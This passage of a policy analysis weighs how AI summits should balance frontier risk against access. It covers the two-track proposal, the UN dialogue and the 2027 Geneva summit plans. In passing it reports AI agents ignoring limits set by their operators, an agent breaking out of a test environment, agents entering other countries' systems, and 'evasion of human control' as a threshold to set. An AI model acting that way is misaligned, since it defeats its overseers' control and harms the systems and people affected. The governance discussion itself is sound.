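His account of black swans is hard to reconcile with his one-in-a-million figure for existential risk. If experts failed to foresee what models would do by April, they have little basis for confidence that something far worse is that unlikely. He was also a little generous to those who were surprised, since the Bletchley governments had named cybersecurity as a special concern in 2023.

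### Whose expectations 2026 supported

People who put extreme risks first had predicted that dangerous capabilities might arrive suddenly, before governments were ready. That is roughly what happened in hacking. They had also warned that AI agents might ignore limits their operators intended, and the disclosed cases support this in a mild form. By July, India's IT ministry was treating access to a frontier model as a key priority for its security, which is hard to reconcile with Abhishek Singh's view in February that the conversation had moved on.

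The gravest predictions remain untested. No one has publicly tied a biological attack to a frontier model, and no agent has resisted every attempt to stop it. This gives some reassurance about earlier models but less about later ones. The autumn attacks do not settle how pressing the extreme risks are either, because criminals did much of the damage with cheap tools and familiar methods.

Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that British officials saw, which favours the people who put everyday trustworthiness first. A hospital would gain more protection this year from updating its software than from a new threshold for frontier models. The forecasts partly support the same view. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Forecasters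 most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes. An error in a power grid's control software is a failure of reliability, the quality that the New Delhi safety group wanted to test.

In 2026, India could not use the best available tool to repair its software until American officials were satisfied about the tool's dangers. This was evidence against the assumption that a country could concentrate on using AI and leave frontier risk to others. A government that wants dependable access to AI therefore has a practical reason to take part in decisions about extreme risk, even if it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

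Ravindran's prediction of a new equilibrium is the one people can check soonest. If he is right, successful attacks should become rarer as more programmers use AI to fix their code. By early December, successful attacks were still increasing, as he had said they might in the short term.

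## One summit for both aims, or two forums

Countries may want both a say in decisions about extreme risk and access to AI. They could pursue both aims at one summit, divide the summit into two parts, or leave one aim to another forum. Their choice will affect who hears about a dangerous model, who sets limits on it, and what other countries can ask for in return.

### The two-track proposal

Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposed dividing the meetings into two tracks. Lucia Velasco is an economist at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. Her 29 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, several researchers from Chinese institutions, two Google DeepMind employees and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. Not all of them agree with every recommendation.

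Track 1 would cover the governance of "advanced AI", meaning frontier models and equally powerful specialised systems. A core group of governments would negotiate, with the leading companies present, possibly as observers. In Track 2, a wider group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public and how it might affect society. Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1.

| | Practice so far | Proposal |
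|---|---|---|
| Host | Governments settle on one case by case | Core members bid, and vote two years ahead, with regions taking turns where possible |
| Secretariat | The host's own officials | A small team that stays from one summit to the next, plus the host's staff |
| Participants | The host invites them | A core group that meets set criteria, and a wider group of guests |
| Agenda | The host sets it | Core members plan Track 1 over several years; the host sets Track 2 |
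| Timing | A summit every six to twelve months | A yearly summit, with technical meetings in between |

The previous, current and next hosts would also plan together. These arrangements address each new host's freedom to drop the last one's unfinished work, which hurt the Seoul commitments. A permanent team could have put the risk thresholds on the Paris agenda, though it could not have made anyone agree to them.

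The membership rules are harder to defend. Velasco and colleagues would choose core members by criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent, regulation and authority over frontier developers. Their provisional list has 15 countries and the European Union, but no country from Africa or Latin America, not even Kenya, which belongs to the international testing network. The list also omits Switzerland. Only core members could bid to host, so Switzerland could not have offered to hold the 2027 summit, even though the proposal recommends neutral venues.

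The two tracks also separate the dangers of advanced AI from its benefits, rather than extreme risks from everyday harms. A biased welfare system that runs on old software would have no clear place in either track. The paper considers a wider agenda, including manipulated content and misinformation, but raises the concern that it would entangle the summits in disputes over social media. Its plan would therefore protect work on extreme risks without ensuring that anyone worked on everyday harms.

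### What a small group could do better

Some information is too sensitive to share with 90 governments. Velasco told Transformer that if a new model had shown signs of rogue behaviour at a particular facility, it "wouldn't make sense" to discuss the model with every country. She asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with one of the countries least advanced in AI.

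This is a good argument for a small meeting, but the meeting may need to be even smaller than the proposed core group. The United States and China are both on the list, and neither would want to tell the other exactly what its best model can do to a computer network. Core members might share testing methods and warnings while keeping the most sensitive results to themselves.

A small group can also act faster. By the time the United Nations opened its first global dialogue on AI on 6 July 2026, the American government had already lifted most of its June order against Anthropic's models. A yearly summit of 16 members would have missed the episode too, so acting faster depends on the meetings between summits and on officials who can call one another at short notice.

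The third advantage is that a limit agreed by the governments of the United States and China would cover most of the developers that matter. In 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, according to figures a co-chair gave in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The two countries also had about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

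Anton Leicht told Perrigo that, because of this concentration, nothing forces governments to coordinate globally. His argument also counts against the core group, because most of its members don't build frontier models either. The American and Chinese governments would have no more reason to coordinate in a smaller group. Neither signed the September 2026 statement on frontier AI, which came from a group about the size that Velasco and her co-authors had in mind.

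Other countries have some leverage too. The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Such powers can be used to hurt a developer or its home government, but they are far from enough to control what American and Chinese companies train.

### What outsiders would lose

People everywhere have a claim to a say because they bear the risk, and leaving them out can also create gaps in testing. The Costa Rican co-chair of the UN session argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". Countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks testers measure, which languages they use and whose certificates count. If no core member speaks Amharic, for instance, the core group might not check whether a model refuses to help with weapons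 when asked in Amharic, and an attacker anywhere could exploit that gap.

A closed group may also favor its own members. Under the proposal, the core countries would choose the hosts and plan the main agenda, and their committee could propose guests for the wider track. They would negotiate limits on companies based in their own territory, with those companies present. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a few powerful nations might dominate a group with fixed membership and suggest reviewing the criteria periodically, but the existing members would presumably do the reviewing.

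*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) calls for the United Nations to be at the centre instead. It argues that single countries and regions struggle to constrain AI, yet no country can escape its effects. It also criticises export controls, as the Chinese government does. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body, and most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions.

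Ó hÉigeartaigh argued after Paris for keeping extreme risks separate, and Yi Zeng is one of Velasco's co-authors. The positions are compatible if specialists meet within an overall UN framework. The disagreement would then be about whether the specialists must answer to the wider membership.

### Access in exchange for safeguards

The best argument for a single summit is that governments could offer progress on one aim in return for progress on the other. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and another of Velasco's co-authors, describes such a bargain in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). It is modelled on the international rules for nuclear energy. An International AI Agency would help countries share the benefits of AI and would check that they followed common safeguards. Countries without a certified system of frontier regulation could not import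 the most advanced chips. Belfield suggests that the summits could develop the safeguards.

The plan depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous numbers of scarce chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken it. The plan also puts the most pressure on countries that import chips, few of which train frontier models. The United States, whose companies design the chips and build most of the models, would have little reason to fear losing access to chips.

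A fairer bargain would bind the suppliers too. Kenya, for example, could promise to secure any data centre that runs a frontier model and to report serious incidents. In return, the American government could promise to give notice before cutting off a model that Kenyan hospitals use, except in an emergency. Governments could not easily make that exchange if one forum dealt only with access and another only with safeguards.

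Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar gives a political reason for covering both subjects at one summit. He told Singh that people cannot have a global conversation about risk without some attention to what everybody stands to gain. A government that has gained something for its clinics may be more willing to discuss loss of control. The New Delhi summit was only a partial test of this idea, because the governments there discussed the gains but put almost nothing about the risks into their text.

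### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly has created two bodies that could take over much of the broad track. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and civil society to discuss it. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended. They met to consider whether AI could benefit everyone safely, fairly and without "catastrophic harm", according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

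The second day included a session on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The organisers framed it around interoperability, which means making different countries' rules work together. One facilitator compared this to travel adapters, which let people use a laptop in countries with different sockets. Costa Rica proposed that, before the 2027 dialogue, countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in several languages. Later, they might accept one another's test results.

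An engineer from the Indian company Infosys described the difficulty of matching requirements across different rulebooks, which his team had tried to do with AI. "Transparency" in an international technical standard meant that a model had to be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence, so a company could satisfy one and fail the other. A Japanese adviser was more encouraging. His government had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with a Southeast Asian one and found far more in common than in conflict.

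These proposals mostly help with everyday trustworthiness. A health ministry in a small country could rely on another country's test of a medical chatbot instead of paying for its own. Extreme risk also came up. Secretary-General António Guterres had called the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and ways to verify them. The other co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, wanted precautions against the most severe risks, based on independent experts' advice. But Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, stressed that the dialogue is "not a top-down platform", and his suggestions for cooperation were not binding.

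The Costa Rican co-chair also said that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, were still not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions. The UN had given the same number in 2024. At least 25 of those countries had since endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so either the figure is out of date or the panel does not count a signature as meaningful engagement.

### What Switzerland has planned

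The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss government says it has left the plan open enough to respond to new developments. In June 2025, BAKOM reported that the government also hoped to draw attention to international law and fundamental rights.

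In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss government names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda.

Both priorities are closer to New Delhi's than to Bletchley's. "Safe use" covers a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose, but not obviously an agent that breaks out of a test environment, because that harm occurs before any customer has used the product. The Swiss could read the phrase more broadly, though nothing they have published commits them to that.

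GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises early advice from a roundtable and 52 written submissions. Contributors wanted open and trusted infrastructure, AI literacy, protection of human rights and tools that would outlast the summit. They also raised military AI and autonomous weapons, but catastrophic risk from frontier models was not a leading theme. The survey was not representative, and contributors might answer differently now, because the roundtable met on 1 April, six days before Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

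In New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider compared AI to engines, which people govern through thousands of separate rules (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Countries coordinate more closely on aircraft than on cars because aircraft cross borders and most cars stay local. By that reasoning, frontier models need tighter international rules than tenant-screening software does. Schneider also promised to build on all four earlier summits, including Bletchley and Seoul.

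| Forum | Members or participants | Aim it mainly favours |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Scientists, serving all UN members | Evidence for both |
| UN Global Dialogue | More than 170 countries in 2026, with companies and civil society | Everyday trustworthiness and wider participation |
| International testing network | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Extreme risks, with some everyday testing |
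| Geneva summit | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Prosperity and everyday trustworthiness |

The broad track therefore has two large meetings in 2027, while extreme risks have a technical network but no regular meeting of political leaders. This strengthens the case for devoting part of the Geneva summit to frontier models. The Swiss could do so without excluding anyone from the summit by having a small closed session report to the full meeting.

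### Decisions to watch in Geneva

Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, wrote in November that the summit must not end with only a nice group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*). Several decisions would show whether one summit can do serious work on both aims:

- **Old promises.** Companies owe their New Delhi usage findings by the time of the summit. The hosts could ask the same companies to report on their Seoul risk thresholds, which would require no new pledge.
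- **Thresholds.** A smaller group could adopt provisional limits for help with biological weapons and for evasion of human control, then publish enough detail for other countries to use them.
- **Seats.** The hosts could reserve places in that group for countries without frontier developers, and let those countries choose who fills them.
- **Incidents.** Governments could agree on a contact point and a deadline for warning a country whose systems an agent has entered. Australia waited about three months to hear of the Medicare breach.
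- **Access.** Supplier countries could promise notice before withdrawing a model that foreign hospitals or security agencies rely on, in return for better protection of the model.
- **Money for tests.** Translators would need up to 900 hours to adapt the English and Korean collection of harmful and harmless requests to another language. At an assumed 100 francs an hour, ten languages would cost at most 900,000 francs, or 15 percent of the cost of the main event.

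The thresholds and the access promise are the hardest, because they would limit what powerful governments and companies may do. A separate forum for extreme risks would look more necessary if the Geneva summit produced only usage data and multilingual tests. If the summit produced only thresholds agreed in private, countries outside the group would have good reason to prefer the UN.

The hosts can also decide who checks the results. The United Arab Emirates will hold the 2028 summit, and the Swiss president has said he looks forward to working with it, according to Swissinfo. Indian, Swiss and Emirati officials could therefore form the planning group of three successive hosts that Velasco and colleagues recommend. The group could start by publishing a list of what each government and company promised in Geneva, with dates, so that the Emirati hosts can ask in 2028 whether those promises were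 kept.
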